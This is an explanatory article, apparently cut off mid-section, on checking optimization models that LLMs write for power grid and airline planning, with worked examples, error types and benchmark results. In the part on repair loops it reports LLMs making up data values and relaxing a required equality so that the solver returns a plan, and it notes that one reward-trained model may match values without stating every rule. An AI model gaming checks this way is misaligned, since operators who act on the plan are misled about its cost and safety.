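# Checking AI-Written Optimization Models Before They Plan Power Grids and Flights

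## From a written request to a solved plan

In mathematical optimization, people write a decision problem as equations and a computer looks for the best plan the equations allow. Grid operators use it to choose which power plants run and how much each one produces. Airlines use it to manage ticket sales and to schedule aircraft and crews. The written problem is called an *optimization model*, or formulation. It has decision variables (the quantities to choose), an objective (the quantity to make as small or as large as possible), constraints (the conditions a plan has to meet) and the data used in these parts. A *solver* is the software that finds the best values of the variables.

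Solvers are mature, and writing the model is the harder work. *OptiMUS* (Udell) calls solvers "extremely reliable" and modelling a job for experts that starts with understanding the business. Modellers tend to have long training. *OptiMUS-0.3* (AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 81% of the commercial users of Gurobi, a widely used solver, had advanced degrees.

A large language model (LLM), an AI system that reads and writes text and code, can now write the optimization model from a person's plain-English description of the problem. The solver then uses that model to produce a plan. If the model doesn't match the problem the person had in mind, the plan may be wrong without any error message.

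### Three plants, one hour

Suppose a planner writes the following request. Demand in the next hour will be 90 megawatts (MW). The plan must keep 30 MW of reserve, which is spare capacity that running plants hold ready in case a plant fails or the forecast is wrong. Plant A supplies up to 100 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Plant B supplies 10 to 60 MW at $30 per MWh, plus $300 to switch it on. Plant C supplies 10 to 60 MW at $45 per MWh, plus $200 to switch it on.

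Five decision variables are enough. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the output of each plant in MW. Let *y* equal 1 if plant B is on and 0 if it is off, and let *z* do the same for plant C. Plant A has no switching charge and no minimum output, so the model treats it as running throughout. Because the plan covers a single hour, one megawatt of output is also one megawatt-hour of energy. The objective is to minimize the cost in dollars,

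$$20a + 30b + 300y + 45c + 200z$$

subject to

$$a + b + c = 90$$

$$(100 - a) + (60y - b) + (60z - c) \ge 30$$

$$0 \le a \le 100, \quad 10y \le b \le 60y, \quad 10z \le c \le 60z, \quad y, z \in \{0, 1\}$$

The first constraint makes supply equal demand. The second adds up the unused capacity of the running plants. A plant that is off contributes nothing, because its 60 MW is multiplied by zero. The last line links output to the switches. When *y* is 0, plant B's output must be 0, and when *y* is 1, it can be anywhere from 10 to 60. Models like this one, with straight-line costs and some yes-or-no variables, are called mixed-integer linear programs.

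The reserve constraint turns out to be simpler than it looks. Since the three outputs add up to 90, it reduces to 60*y* + 60*z* ≥ 20, so at least one of B and C has to run. Whichever one runs should stay at its 10 MW minimum, since every further megawatt would replace cheaper power from A. Four cases remain:

| Plants running | Cheapest outputs | Spare capacity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A 90 | 10 MW (too little) | $1,800 |
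| A and B | A 80, B 10 | 70 MW | $2,200 |
| A and C | A 80, C 10 | 70 MW | $2,250 |
| A, B and C | A 70, B 10, C 10 | 130 MW | $2,650 |

The best plan runs A at 80 MW and B at 10 MW for $2,200. Plant C has the lower switching charge, but its power is so expensive that using it would cost $50 more overall.

A hundred plants over 24 hours have 2,400 on-off switches, which allow too many combinations to list. One standard method, branch and bound, avoids listing them all by first letting the switches take fractional values. In the example, the cheapest fractional solution has plant B one-third on and costs about $1,933, so no real plan can cost less. The solver then splits the problem by whether B is on or off. The lowest cost is $2,200 with B on and $2,250 with B off, where the reserve constraint requires C. These two cases cover every plan, so $2,200 is a proven optimum.

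### How an LLM produces the model

Systems that automate this work go through roughly the same stages: they take in a request, extract the data, write the mathematics, turn it into code, run a solver and report the result. *Planning Anything with Rigor* (Hao, Zhang and Fan, 2024) describes one such system, LLMFP (LLM-Based Formalized Programming), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The paper's running example is a coffee company that buys beans from three suppliers, roasts them at two facilities and ships the coffee to three shops at the lowest cost.

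LLMFP starts from three pieces of text: a description of the task, background information such as capacities and prices, and a question. An LLM then lists the goal, the decision variables and the constraints in ordinary language. The hard part is finding the constraints that nobody writes down. A coffee company would hardly think to mention that a roastery cannot ship more coffee than it roasts, or that no shipment can be negative. Similarly, the power-plant request doesn't include the fact that a plant that is off produces nothing, but the model needs a constraint for it. To find such constraints, LLMFP's prompt has the LLM consider how each pair of variables is related before it gives its list. When Hao and colleagues removed this stage, the share of coffee questions for which GPT-4o reached the optimal plan fell from 64.7% to 8.6%.

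Next the LLM fills in a structured record for each variable, with its name, whether the solver chooses its value, how many values it has, which data it depends on, what it stands for and which requirement applies to it. For plant B's output, the requirement would be the range from 10 to 60 MW. The LLM uses these records to write a Python program that passes the problem to Z3, a freely available solver. If the program crashes, the LLM rewrites it, up to five times.

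After the solver finishes, the LLM puts the result into a fixed format and comments on whether it meets the goal, satisfies the constraints and makes sense. This check should catch errors such as a plan to ship a negative amount of coffee, which can lower the calculated cost if no constraint forbids it. The LLM then grades its earlier steps, rewrites the first one it judges wrong and reruns the rest, for at most five rounds. The user gets the plan once every step has passed.

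Across nine test problems, LLMFP found the optimal plan 83.7% of the time with GPT-4o and 86.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. On the five problems with many constraints, it found the optimal plan about 80% of the time with either LLM, while OpenAI's o1-preview, asked for a plan directly without a solver, did so 29.7% of the time. These results are a good reason to have the LLM write the optimization model and leave the search to a solver.

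Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the system needs a clear and detailed description. One group of coffee questions asked what had led to the decision to use a particular supplier. LLMFP could answer with either the best plan that used that supplier or the best plan that didn't. The answer key gave the plan without the supplier, and the researchers concede that the wording would confuse people too. A worked example in the prompt helped more with these questions than with any other group.

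Newer systems keep the same basic structure. *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the LLM write down sets (the lists the model ranges over, such as plants or hours), parameters, variables, objective and constraints in a file that it can edit later. The LLM then writes code, runs it, reads the output and revises. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, averaged 46.5% accuracy over nine benchmarks with a single attempt, 65.2% when it could run and revise its code, and 67.5% when it also had the editable file. Most of the gain came from letting the LLM see what its code did, which presumably helps most when the code visibly fails.

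Test problems of this sort are usually short texts, often with the numbers included. Real problems can be far longer; AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues mention an energy-system problem with 60 pages of documentation. In *ORPilot*, Xie (2026) criticizes earlier tools for assuming a clean and complete specification, when a business has ambiguous descriptions and large raw data files. For a real grid, the extraction stage means finding the right limits and prices for every plant before anyone writes an equation.

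### What "optimal" certifies

When a solver reports that a plan is optimal, it has shown, up to a small numerical tolerance, that the plan is *feasible*, meaning it satisfies every constraint in the model, and that no other feasible plan does better on the model's objective. In symbols, if *F* is the set of feasible plans and *f* is the objective to be minimized, the solver has shown that its plan *x*\* lies in *F* and that *f*(*x*\*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *x* in *F*.

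Both *F* and *f* come from the model. The certificate doesn't cover whether *F* matches what the grid's rules allow, or whether *f* ranks plans as the user would. A model is *faithful* if it allows the same plans as the real problem and ranks them the same way. If the LLM had left out the reserve constraint in the three-plant example, the solver would have returned plant A at 90 MW for $1,800 and correctly reported that as optimal for the model it received.

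The certificate does not show that the request itself was right either. If plant A fails under the $2,200 plan, the grid loses 80 MW and plant B can add only 50 MW. The planner asked for 30 MW of reserve and got 70 MW, but even that would not cover the failure. Someone who knows the grid has to judge whether 30 MW was the right amount to request.

One product announcement shows how easily this condition is overlooked. In November 2026, the open-source optimization library ojAlgo offered a tool that lets AI assistants such as Claude write a model and send it to a solver. ojAlgo's *Solve Optimisation Models from Your AI Assistant* (2026) warns that an assistant reasoning its way to a plan may well be wrong, but says of the solver that "when it says OPTIMAL, the result is a proven optimum." The optimum is proven only for the model, which the assistant wrote from a paragraph the user typed.

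The announcement's example shows how a missing constraint can go unnoticed. A workshop earns 45 on each chair and 80 on each table. A chair takes 2 machine hours and a table takes 5, there are 400 machine hours available, and the workshop can sell at most 100 chairs and 40 tables. The solver's answer is 100 chairs and 40 tables for a profit of 7,700, which the announcement says is not an estimate. Those quantities use exactly 400 hours, so the assistant could have left out the machine-hours constraint and the solver would have returned the same plan and the same verdict. The tool returns an error if the model's text breaks the rules of the format, but leaving out a constraint doesn't break them.

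MIT's *Researchers teach LLMs to solve complex planning challenges* (2025) states that the solver gives the right answer as long as its inputs are correct, and that any mistakes come from the formulation. Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026) state the same condition in their survey of the field, *Large Language Models as Optimizers*.

### The people involved

A plan like this involves several roles, and one person may fill more than one. The user wants the plan and writes the request. A domain expert, such as a flight dispatcher or a crew planner, knows the operation and its rules. A modeller is trained to write and read optimization models. The operator carries out the plan in a control room or an airline's operations centre. The vendor supplies the solver, the LLM or the software that connects them.

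As *OptiChat* describes it, optimization experts usually build the models, and practitioners without that expertise use them but often have trouble interpreting the results. LLMFP aims to change that. Its senior author, Chuchu Fan, told MIT that the group hoped LLMs would let non-experts use solvers. If that works, users can do without a modeller, but nobody will ask them the questions a modeller would have asked unless the LLM does.

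*OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether LLMs ask clients questions. It gave 11 recent LLMs the clients' original materials for 31 tasks from paid industrial projects, with identifying details removed. A simulated client answered questions about the business but gave no modelling advice. Each LLM asked between 86.7% and 98.3% of its questions before writing any solver code. Depending on the LLM, between 10.6% and 37.0% of these early questions led to the confirmed fix of a specific problem. For one LLM, the figure was about 71% for questions it asked when it had a complete plan that had not yet passed its own checks. This comparison is somewhat biased towards late questions, because many early ones are routine requests for rules, made before there is anything to fix. Even so, the LLMs seldom went back to the client once they had results to ask about.

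### Live operation and research

Both industries have long used optimization. Grid operators use it for unit commitment (which plants to switch on, hour by hour), economic dispatch (how to share output among the running plants) and optimal power flow, or OPF, which also enforces the network's physical limits. Airlines use it to schedule crews and aircraft and to decide which bookings to accept at which fare. American Airlines estimated that a booking system of this kind brought in $1.4 billion of extra revenue over three years. *Position* (2026) revisits this case as a precedent for optimization in computing.

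There is much less public evidence of LLMs writing the models for live plans. The clearest commercial case in the survey by Peran and colleagues is OptiGuide, which answers supply-chain questions at Microsoft with 93% accuracy. Its LLM does less than LLMFP's because it adds short pieces of code to an existing model. *DSL or Code?* (Ayoughi, Dewar and colleagues, 2026) evaluates LLM-generated optimization models in a case study at Kinaxis, a supply-chain software company. ojAlgo's free public server is for tests, not production, but its vendor offers a version that companies can run themselves.

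Power companies report using AI, but mostly for jobs other than writing optimization models. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, lists demand forecasting and setting maintenance priorities, and reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use. Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, reports $20 million saved through AI dispatch optimization. Savings like that can come from feeding better forecasts into a model that engineers wrote, so the figure is weak evidence that an LLM wrote an optimization model.

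LLM-written grid models appear mainly in research. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) review work that turns written descriptions into unit-commitment models, and judge that the skills of LLM agents "have barely reached" engineering work that needs verified computation. *Grid-Mind* (2026) likewise says LLM agents for power system operations are at an early stage, and *PFAgent* (2026) identifies several gaps to close before they can serve as practical assistants. Grid companies are taking an interest, and staff of a China Southern Power Grid research institute helped develop *ProOPF* (2026), a test of how well LLMs write OPF models. In the preliminary trials of *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026), four LLM agents performed well overall on three grid-study tasks, but one missed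 a critical contingency (an equipment failure the plan must allow for).

There is even less evidence for airlines. MIT only suggests that LLMFP could be applied to crew scheduling. None of these accounts describes a control room or an airline acting on a plan whose model an LLM wrote. Some may already be doing so, since companies do not publish everything they run.

The tasks in *OR-License* give the best idea of how ready the technology is, because clients had paid for the original work and accepted the experts' solutions. Wang and colleagues judged each plan with a hidden checker built from the client's requirements, so an LLM could not pass by satisfying a faulty model of its own. The best performer, Grok 4.6, passed 88.39% of its runs. When their plans passed, the 11 LLMs scored between 96.9% and 101.0% of the experts' results on the objective. The LLMs fell short of the experts mostly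 by failing to deliver a plan that met every requirement.

Regulatory filings may soon reveal more about how the power industry uses AI. In September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and their policies for controlling those uses. According to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*, the regulators acted because the actual extent of AI in utility operations "remains unclear."

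## How a model goes wrong without an error message

Without its reserve constraint, the three-plant model schedules plant A alone, and its plan costs $400 less than the correct one. If demand then turns out to be 105 MW and plants B and C take longer than an hour to start, the operator has to cut off 5 MW of customer demand, because plant A can supply only 100 MW. Under the correct plan, which costs $2,200, plant B would already be running at 10 MW, and the operator would only have to raise plant A from 80 to 95 MW.

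If a model is missing a constraint, nothing in the solver's output shows the mistake. Removing a constraint never rules out a plan, so the lowest cost can only fall or stay the same. If it falls, a planner who chooses between the two versions by cost will choose the one that lacks the constraint.

### Seven mistakes in one small model

A reserve constraint can also be present but have no effect, and other parts of the model can fail differently. Each row below the first shows the correct model with one change.

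| Kind of error | Change to the model | "Optimal" plan | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | A 80, B 10 | $2,200 |
| Wrong objective | Plant C's switching charge left out | A 80, C 10 | $2,050 |
| Wrong variable type | On-off switches may take fractional values | A 86.7, B 3.3 (one-third on) | $1,933 |
| Missing constraint | No reserve rule | A 90 | $1,800 |
| Weakened constraint | Reserve counts plants that are off | A 90 | $1,800 |
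| Reversed constraint | Reserve of at most 30 MW, not at least 30 | A 90 | $1,800 |
| Wrong unit | Reserve entered as 0.03, the figure in gigawatts | A 90 | $1,800 |
| Code departs from the mathematics | Minimum outputs written down but not coded | A 90, C on at 0 | $2,000 |

The four reserve mistakes all lead to the same plan. The weakened version is the most deceptive, because a reviewer searching for a reserve constraint would find one:

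$$(100 - a) + (60 - b) + (60 - c) \ge 30$$

The constraint counts the capacity of plants B and C whether or not they are running. Since the outputs add up to 90, its left side is always 130, so it never excludes anything.

Two of the other mistakes are visible in the plan. Plant B runs at 3.3 MW, below its 10 MW minimum, and plant C runs without producing anything. Someone reading a three-line plan would probably notice, but someone reading a plan for a hundred plants over 24 hours might not. The wrong objective is harder to spot because the resulting plan breaks no rule. That plan actually costs $2,250, which is $50 more than necessary and $200 more than the solver reported.

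*OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors like these into four families with 83 types: 18 for the objective, 18 for the variables, 31 for the constraints and 16 for the implementation, meaning code that doesn't match the mathematics. Wrong numbers have no separate family, so a price attached to the wrong plant counts as an objective error, a misused threshold as a constraint error, and an outdated coefficient in the program as an implementation error. A few types, such as failing to exploit sparse data, would slow the solver rather than make the plan wrong.

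Some of the 83 types are subtler than anything in the table. In one example, a planner of refrigerated deliveries wants to shorten the longest route, to limit overtime and the risk to the cargo. The faulty model instead minimizes the total distance all the vehicles travel. Both objectives are about distance, but minimizing the total can leave one driver with a very long route. Another type turns a firm rule into a preference, so the solver may break it and incur a penalty.

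An LLM can also add an assumption that the problem text doesn't support. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes three test problems with startup costs in which the LLM assumed that every unit was off at the beginning. This assumption materially affected the startup costs.

### How often experts find each kind

Li, Guo and colleagues gave 13 LLMs the same 484 problems to see which errors they make. Experts in operations research then read all 6,292 outputs, comparing the problem text, the mathematics and the code. They found at least one error in 2,084 outputs, or 33%. The table shows how many outputs had errors from each family, and one output can appear in several rows.

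| Family | All 13 LLMs (6,292 outputs) | Kimi-K2.5 (484) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (484) | ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B (484) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 92 | 1 | 2 | 35 |
| Variables | 1,126 | 46 | 69 | 91 |
| Constraints | 571 | 22 | 20 | 163 |
| Implementation | 675 | 6 | 0 | 11 |

The total of 675 implementation cases is misleading. One small LLM, Qwen3-4B, accounts for 397 of them, and many of those were probably visible failures, though the labels don't separate crashes from silent errors. If the code faithfully copied a mathematical error, the experts labelled only the mathematics, to avoid counting the mistake twice.

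Wrong objectives are rare for almost every LLM in the group. Code that departs from the mathematics is also rare among the stronger general-purpose LLMs. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus made no implementation errors in 484 problems each, but their outputs still had wrong variables in 14% and 17% of cases, respectively, and wrong constraints in 4% and 3%.

The labels don't record which variable errors were most frequent. A likely candidate is giving a variable the wrong type, which lets the solver choose 2.7 of something that comes only in whole units. *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a common failure, and its prompt has the LLM consider whether a fraction would make physical sense for each variable.

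In their survey, Peran and colleagues instead put missing or incorrect constraints first, especially those that depend on unstated knowledge of the field, followed by wrong variable types, wrongly extracted numbers and wrong objectives. Both rankings put wrong objectives last. The test problems may explain part of the difference. The 484 problems were easy enough that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made too few errors to study, so Li, Guo and colleagues left them out. They warn that both models can still get the structure of harder problems wrong.

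Implementation errors still occur in some systems. Wu and colleagues sorted 688 errors from four systems that use general-purpose LLMs without extra training, and 24.3% of them concerned the code or the reporting of results. In LLMs with extra training on optimization, errors in balances and bounds were the largest group, at 31.3%. A balance constraint requires, for example, that supply equals demand, or that today's stock equals yesterday's stock plus deliveries minus sales.

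### Why a matching value does not prove a model right

Most benchmarks only compare the objective value that the solver reports with a reference value, rather than checking the model as those experts did. An incorrect model can easily produce a matching value.

Let *F* be the set of plans that the real rules allow, *F*′ the larger set allowed when the model lacks one constraint, and *f*(*x*) the cost of plan *x*. The correct optimum is *x*\*, and the faulty model's optimum is *x*′. Since *F*′ contains every plan in *F*, *f*(*x*′) ≤ *f*(*x*\*). If *x*′ also satisfies the missing constraint, it is in *F*, where no plan costs less than *x*\*, so *f*(*x*\*) ≤ *f*(*x*′) and the two costs are equal. Matching costs therefore show only that the missing constraint did not change the lowest cost for this data.

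Suppose the LLM copied the 30 MW reserve as 15. With demand at 90 MW, plant A alone leaves 10 MW spare, which is too little under either figure, so the correct and faulty models both switch on plant B, at a total cost of $2,200. Any reserve figure above 10 MW and up to 70 MW would give the same plan at the same cost. When demand falls to 80 MW the next hour, plant A alone leaves 20 MW spare. The faulty model allows this plan, although it is 10 MW short of the real requirement.

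Wu and colleagues read all 359 DeepSeek V4 Flash outputs that had the right value and found four wrong optimization models. One left out a rule requiring at least five large boxes, but the best plan used six anyway. Another set a minimum order of 100 chairs instead of 10, under a condition that the best plan never triggered. A third changed the bandwidth of network links that the best path didn't use. The fourth reversed the signs of shortage and surplus in an inventory balance, so unmet demand went unpenalized; the value was still right because the correct model also had a plan with no penalty. Different input data, such as other orders or bandwidths, could have exposed any of these errors.

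Four in 359 is 1.1%, but the rate varies widely between LLMs. Of the 6,292 outputs that Li, Guo and colleagues collected, 4,788 had the right value, but 580 of those (12%) were still wrong. The rate ranged from 1.0% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 31.1% for ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B, a small LLM with extra training on optimization. The four LLMs with such training had a combined rate of 20%, compared with 8% for the nine general-purpose ones. For a strong recent LLM, 1% to 6% seems a better guess than 31%.

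Grading by value can also rank LLMs in the wrong order. SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B had the highest share of matching values among the 13 LLMs, at 90.3%, but experts judged only 71.9% of its outputs fully correct, which put it in seventh place. Its training rewarded it for solver results, which may have taught it to reach the right number but not to state every rule, though the labels are not enough to confirm this.

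A wrong value is stronger evidence that a model is unfaithful than a right value is that it is faithful, but it is not conclusive. Wu and colleagues also had researchers read 330 outputs with the wrong value, without using the reference answers, and the researchers judged nine of the models faithful. The true share of faithful models among outputs with the wrong value is probably higher, because an automatic screen had already set aside the outputs that looked most likely to be correct.

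### Code that solves and code that is correct

Outside a benchmark, the user has no reference value to compare the result with and knows only that the solver returned a plan. How strongly that suggests the model is correct depends heavily on the problem.

Lian and colleagues tested this on RetailOpt-190, a set of 190 inventory problems they wrote. A retailer has to decide what to order and when, while shelf lives, storage limits, delivery times and substitute products affect one another. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote code that produced a feasible plan for 91.1% of the problems (about 173), but the plan's cost matched the reference for only 0.5% (one problem). Claude Opus 4.6 produced a feasible plan for 72.1% and the right cost for 22.6%, so roughly two-thirds of its plans were wrong.

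When the researchers accepted any value within 1% of the reference, the scores rose only to 3.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 26.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, so few of the failures were near misses. Many of the failed optimization models were internally consistent but broke the problem down in a fundamentally different way.

If the model doesn't set the opening stock of older goods to zero, the solver can use stock that doesn't exist to supply every customer at almost no cost. When premium goods may replace basic ones, the model has to let premium stock serve basic demand but not let basic stock serve premium demand. In the researchers' pilot tests, four leading LLMs got that direction wrong about 35% of the time.

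Differences in convention may explain some of the 90-percentage-point gap, though it would take many of them to explain all of it. The prompts described the business but deliberately left out boundary conditions. For example, the reference model charges no storage cost for goods in their last period of shelf life, because it already charges for any that go unsold as waste. An LLM-written model that charges both would miss the reference value, but not every retailer would necessarily call that a mistake. A few of the models counted as correct may also contain errors, because "correct" here means only that the value matches the reference.

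Wrong answers were much rarer on clearer problems. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Costly Models*, ran 11 LLMs on 561 tasks, each already reviewed by at least two experts. Of the 6,171 programs, 4,602 ended with the solver reporting an optimum, and 338 of those (7.3%) had the wrong value, compared with more than 99% for DeepSeek-V3.2 on the retail problems. We can't attribute the whole gap to expert review, because the tasks also differed in subject and structure, and the two studies share only some of their LLMs. Still, an "optimal" status is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of problem produced it.

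### Why solver feedback leaves these errors in place

In a repair loop, the LLM revises its code and reruns it when a run shows a problem. A run shows a problem only if it crashes, or if the solver reports that no feasible plan exists or that the objective can improve without limit. For all seven mistakes in the three-plant table, the solver reports an optimum, so the loop would stop without correcting them.

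Missing constraints are especially hard to catch from solver feedback. A solver reports infeasibility when constraints contradict each other, and removing a constraint cannot create a contradiction. This feedback therefore reveals overly strict constraints far more often than loose or missing ones.

The experiments fit this explanation. When prompted to work in stages, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a plan for 93.7% of the retail problems and the right value for 31.1%. Lian and colleagues then gave it reports of crashes and infeasibility, including the names of the conflicting constraints. The share of problems with a plan rose to 99.5%, but the share with the right value stayed at 31.1%.

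In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared silent and visible errors on IndustryOR, a benchmark of 100 practical problems in its original form. Silent errors were more common. After three rounds of reflecting on its own work, the LLM had corrected 66.7% of the visible errors and 21.4% of the silent ones. Peran and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that attributes only 21% to 31% of failures to pure coding errors, the kind that an error message can help with.

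How much an LLM gains from running and revising its code depends on how often that code fails visibly at first. In tests by Luo and colleagues, revision raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 17.5% to 67.0%, but Qwen3.6-27B's only from 66.5% to 72.5%. All the LLMs they tested with at least 8 billion parameters ended between 65% and 73%, regardless of their starting accuracy. The process seems to fix visible failures and little else.

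Repairing a model can even create silent errors. Lian and colleagues saw LLMs make up data values while repairing code, and had to block changes to the data. An LLM can also get a plan by relaxing a requirement. In one problem that Wu and colleagues reviewed, the text required a total of exactly 500, but the LLM's model allowed 500 or more. The reviewers ruled that infeasibility did not justify relaxing the requirement. Having an LLM retry until the solver returns a result encourages this kind of change.

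Asking an AI to review its own work isn't reliable either. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol checked its own optimization models for errors. It corrected 7.9% of the outputs with wrong values but made 6.6% of the correct ones wrong, so its overall accuracy rose only from 51.2% to 51.7%.

Silent errors are sometimes a minority of failures. In tests by Li, Huang and colleagues, 1,907 programs failed, and in 1,569 of those cases the solver never reported an optimum. Those failures were visible, and feedback could have helped with at least some of them. The 338 silent failures are the problem for someone about to act on a plan, because they produce a plan that can mislead that person about its cost.

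### Scores for recent LLMs

Accuracy depends at least as much on the test as on the LLM. The table gives scores published in 2026, all measured without later repair.

| LLM | Test problems | Right value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 561 expert-reviewed tasks | 91.3% | Li, Huang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 561 expert-reviewed tasks | 79.7% | Li, Huang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 561 expert-reviewed tasks | 78.8% | Li, Huang and colleagues |
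| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 561 expert-reviewed tasks | 78.6% | Li, Huang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Six established benchmarks | 51.2% | Wu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Six established benchmarks | 44.8% | Wu and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 190 retail problems | 22.6% | Lian and colleagues |

DeepSeek V4 Flash appears twice in the table, with scores 34 points apart, and Claude Opus 4.6 appears twice with scores 56 points apart. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 were given different problems and different instructions, so their scores don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is worse. Companies have released stronger LLMs since these tests, and those may well score higher.

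Difficulty also varies within a single test. On the 561 tasks, the 11 LLMs together were right 93.9% of the time when a problem split into independent parts, but only 27.3% of the time on five tasks designed for *column generation*, a technique that adds variables while the solver is working.

Large problems are also harder for LLMs to model correctly. *MIPLIB-NL* is a set of written problems made from industrial-scale optimization models. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B, a mid-sized open LLM, got the right value on 8.9% of them, and on 11.7% after extra training. The same LLM scored 41.0% on a harder-than-average set of ordinary test problems. Larger LLMs presumably do better, but the drop is a reason not to assume that a benchmark score will hold for a full grid or airline schedule.

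### Faulty answer keys

The benchmarks' reference answers are unreliable. Peran and colleagues cite error rates between 15% and 54% in the benchmarks' answers and annotations, with the highest rate in IndustryOR. *EvoOptiGraph* (2026), drawing on another survey, lists logical inconsistencies, ambiguous wording and incorrect answers as the recurring faults.

Published scores can be too low as well as too high, so they aren't necessarily the optimistic upper bounds that Peran and colleagues take them to be. When the reference value is wrong, a faithful model fails the test, which makes the score too low. A score is too high only when a wrong model happens to match the reference value, or when the LLM has learned the expected answer. *NLData2Opt* (2026) acknowledges that LLMs' training data may have included some problems from two popular benchmarks, NLP4LP and MAMO. Nobody can tell from a published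 score which effect is larger.

If 54 of IndustryOR's 100 reference values were wrong, an LLM that modelled every problem correctly would score about 46%, yet Lian and colleagues report 66% for Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 IndustryOR problems. The 54% figure may include ambiguous wording as well as wrong values, Lian and colleagues may have used a corrected version, or LLMs may make some of the same mistakes as the people who wrote the answers.

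Researchers have tried to clean up the benchmarks in different ways. *OptiSkill* (2026) uses a 42-problem version of IndustryOR and a 111-problem version of MAMO's complex set, while *Beyond Verified Answers* (2026) uses corrected versions with 100 and 203 problems. Two papers can therefore report scores on "IndustryOR" after testing largely different problems. Small sets also make small differences look important. Zhou and colleagues report 64.3% for their system on IndustryOR, against 59.5% for the best earlier system. Those percentages fit the 42-problem version, where the lead is two problems.

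Correcting the answer key does not help when the request itself has two meanings. Wu and colleagues set aside nine problems for such reasons. One of them, a landing schedule, says that no plane may land before its target time, but its objective penalizes early landings, which makes sense only if they are allowed. A modeller would have to ask the client which was meant.

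## What wrong models do in power grid planning

Grid models are larger than most benchmark problems, and nearly every constraint in them represents something physical. According to *ProOPF*, optimal power flow for a test grid with only nine nodes has more than 20 variables and more than 60 constraints, while problems in the IndustryOR benchmark average fewer than 15 of each. If an LLM omits a constraint, the operator may not find out until the equipment can't follow the plan.

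### The main constraints

*From Natural Language to Solver-Ready Power System Optimization* (Hu, Zhao and Yue, 2025) lists most of the unit commitment constraints below, and *ProOPF* gives the network constraints. A node, also called a bus, is a point where lines, plants or customers connect.

| Constraint | What it requires | What can happen if the model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Power balance | At every node, power in equals power out | A shortage slows the generators, frequency falls and relays cut customers off |
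| Plant limits | A running plant stays between its minimum and maximum output | The plan counts on power that a plant cannot produce |
| Ramping | A plant's output changes only so fast | Plants fall behind when demand rises quickly |
| Minimum up and down times | A plant that starts runs for some hours, and one that stops stays off for some hours | The plan counts on a plant that cannot restart yet |
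| Reserve | Running plants keep spare capacity | A failure or a bad forecast causes a shortage |
| Line limits | No line carries more than its rating | A line overheats, sags and disconnects, and its load moves to other lines |
| Voltage limits | Voltage stays within a band at every node | Low voltage can collapse, and high voltage makes plants disconnect |
| Any single outage ("N-1") | The grid stays within its limits after losing any one line or plant | The first failure overloads other equipment |

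A model with no power balance would be easy to spot because its cheapest plan would be to generate nothing. A model that balances total supply and demand across the grid, but not at each node, is harder to spot. In that model, the transmission lines have no effect on the plan.

Ramping and minimum up times connect one hour to the next:

$$-R \le p_t - p_{t-1} \le R, \qquad \sum_{s=t-U+1}^{t} v_s \le u_t$$

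In these formulas, *p*ₜ is a plant's output in hour *t* and *R* is the most that output can change in an hour. The switch *u*ₜ is 1 if the plant is on, *v*ₛ is 1 if the plant starts in hour *s*, and *U* is the plant's minimum up time. If the plant started in the last *U* hours, the sum is 1, so the plant has to be on.

Both constraints depend on what happened before the first hour. A sample request in Hu and colleagues' paper covers 24 hours on New England's grid, and the first generator in the request has minimum up and down times of 48 hours. If that generator started yesterday afternoon, it has to run all day today. A model without yesterday's start time could switch it off at 1 a.m. A model that only plans to midnight can also save money by shutting the generator down at 10 p.m., even if the grid will need it the next morning.

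The ramp formula can also be too strict. A plant with a minimum output of 100 MW and a ramp limit of 60 MW per hour could never start, because going from 0 to 100 MW would break the limit. The solver would leave that plant off and schedule more expensive ones, without any error message. Modellers write a separate rule for the hour when a plant starts, and Hu and colleagues included this rule in their prompt.

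### Line limits and outages in a small grid

The network constraints are less intuitive because no one chooses the route that power takes. For example, suppose a city needs 120 MW. Plant 1 is far away and charges $20 per MWh, plant 2 is also outside the city and charges $30, and a plant in the city charges $60. Identical lines connect plant 1 to plant 2, plant 1 to the city, and plant 2 to the city, and each can carry 70 MW. All three plants are large enough, and switching costs are zero.

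Two-thirds of the power that plant 1 sends to the city takes the direct line, and one-third goes past plant 2, because that route is twice as long electrically. Plant 2's power splits the same way, with one-third going past plant 1. If the two plants produce *p*₁ and *p*₂, the direct line from plant 1 therefore carries (2*p*₁ + *p*₂)/3.

| Constraints in the model | Plant 1 | Plant 2 | City plant | Cost | Result on the grid |
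|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power balance for the whole grid | 120 MW | 0 | 0 | $2,400 | The direct line carries 80 MW, 10 too many |
| Line limits added | 90 MW | 30 MW | 0 | $2,700 | Within limits until a line into the city fails |
| Any single line outage added | 70 MW | 0 | 50 MW | $4,400 | Within limits after any one line fails |

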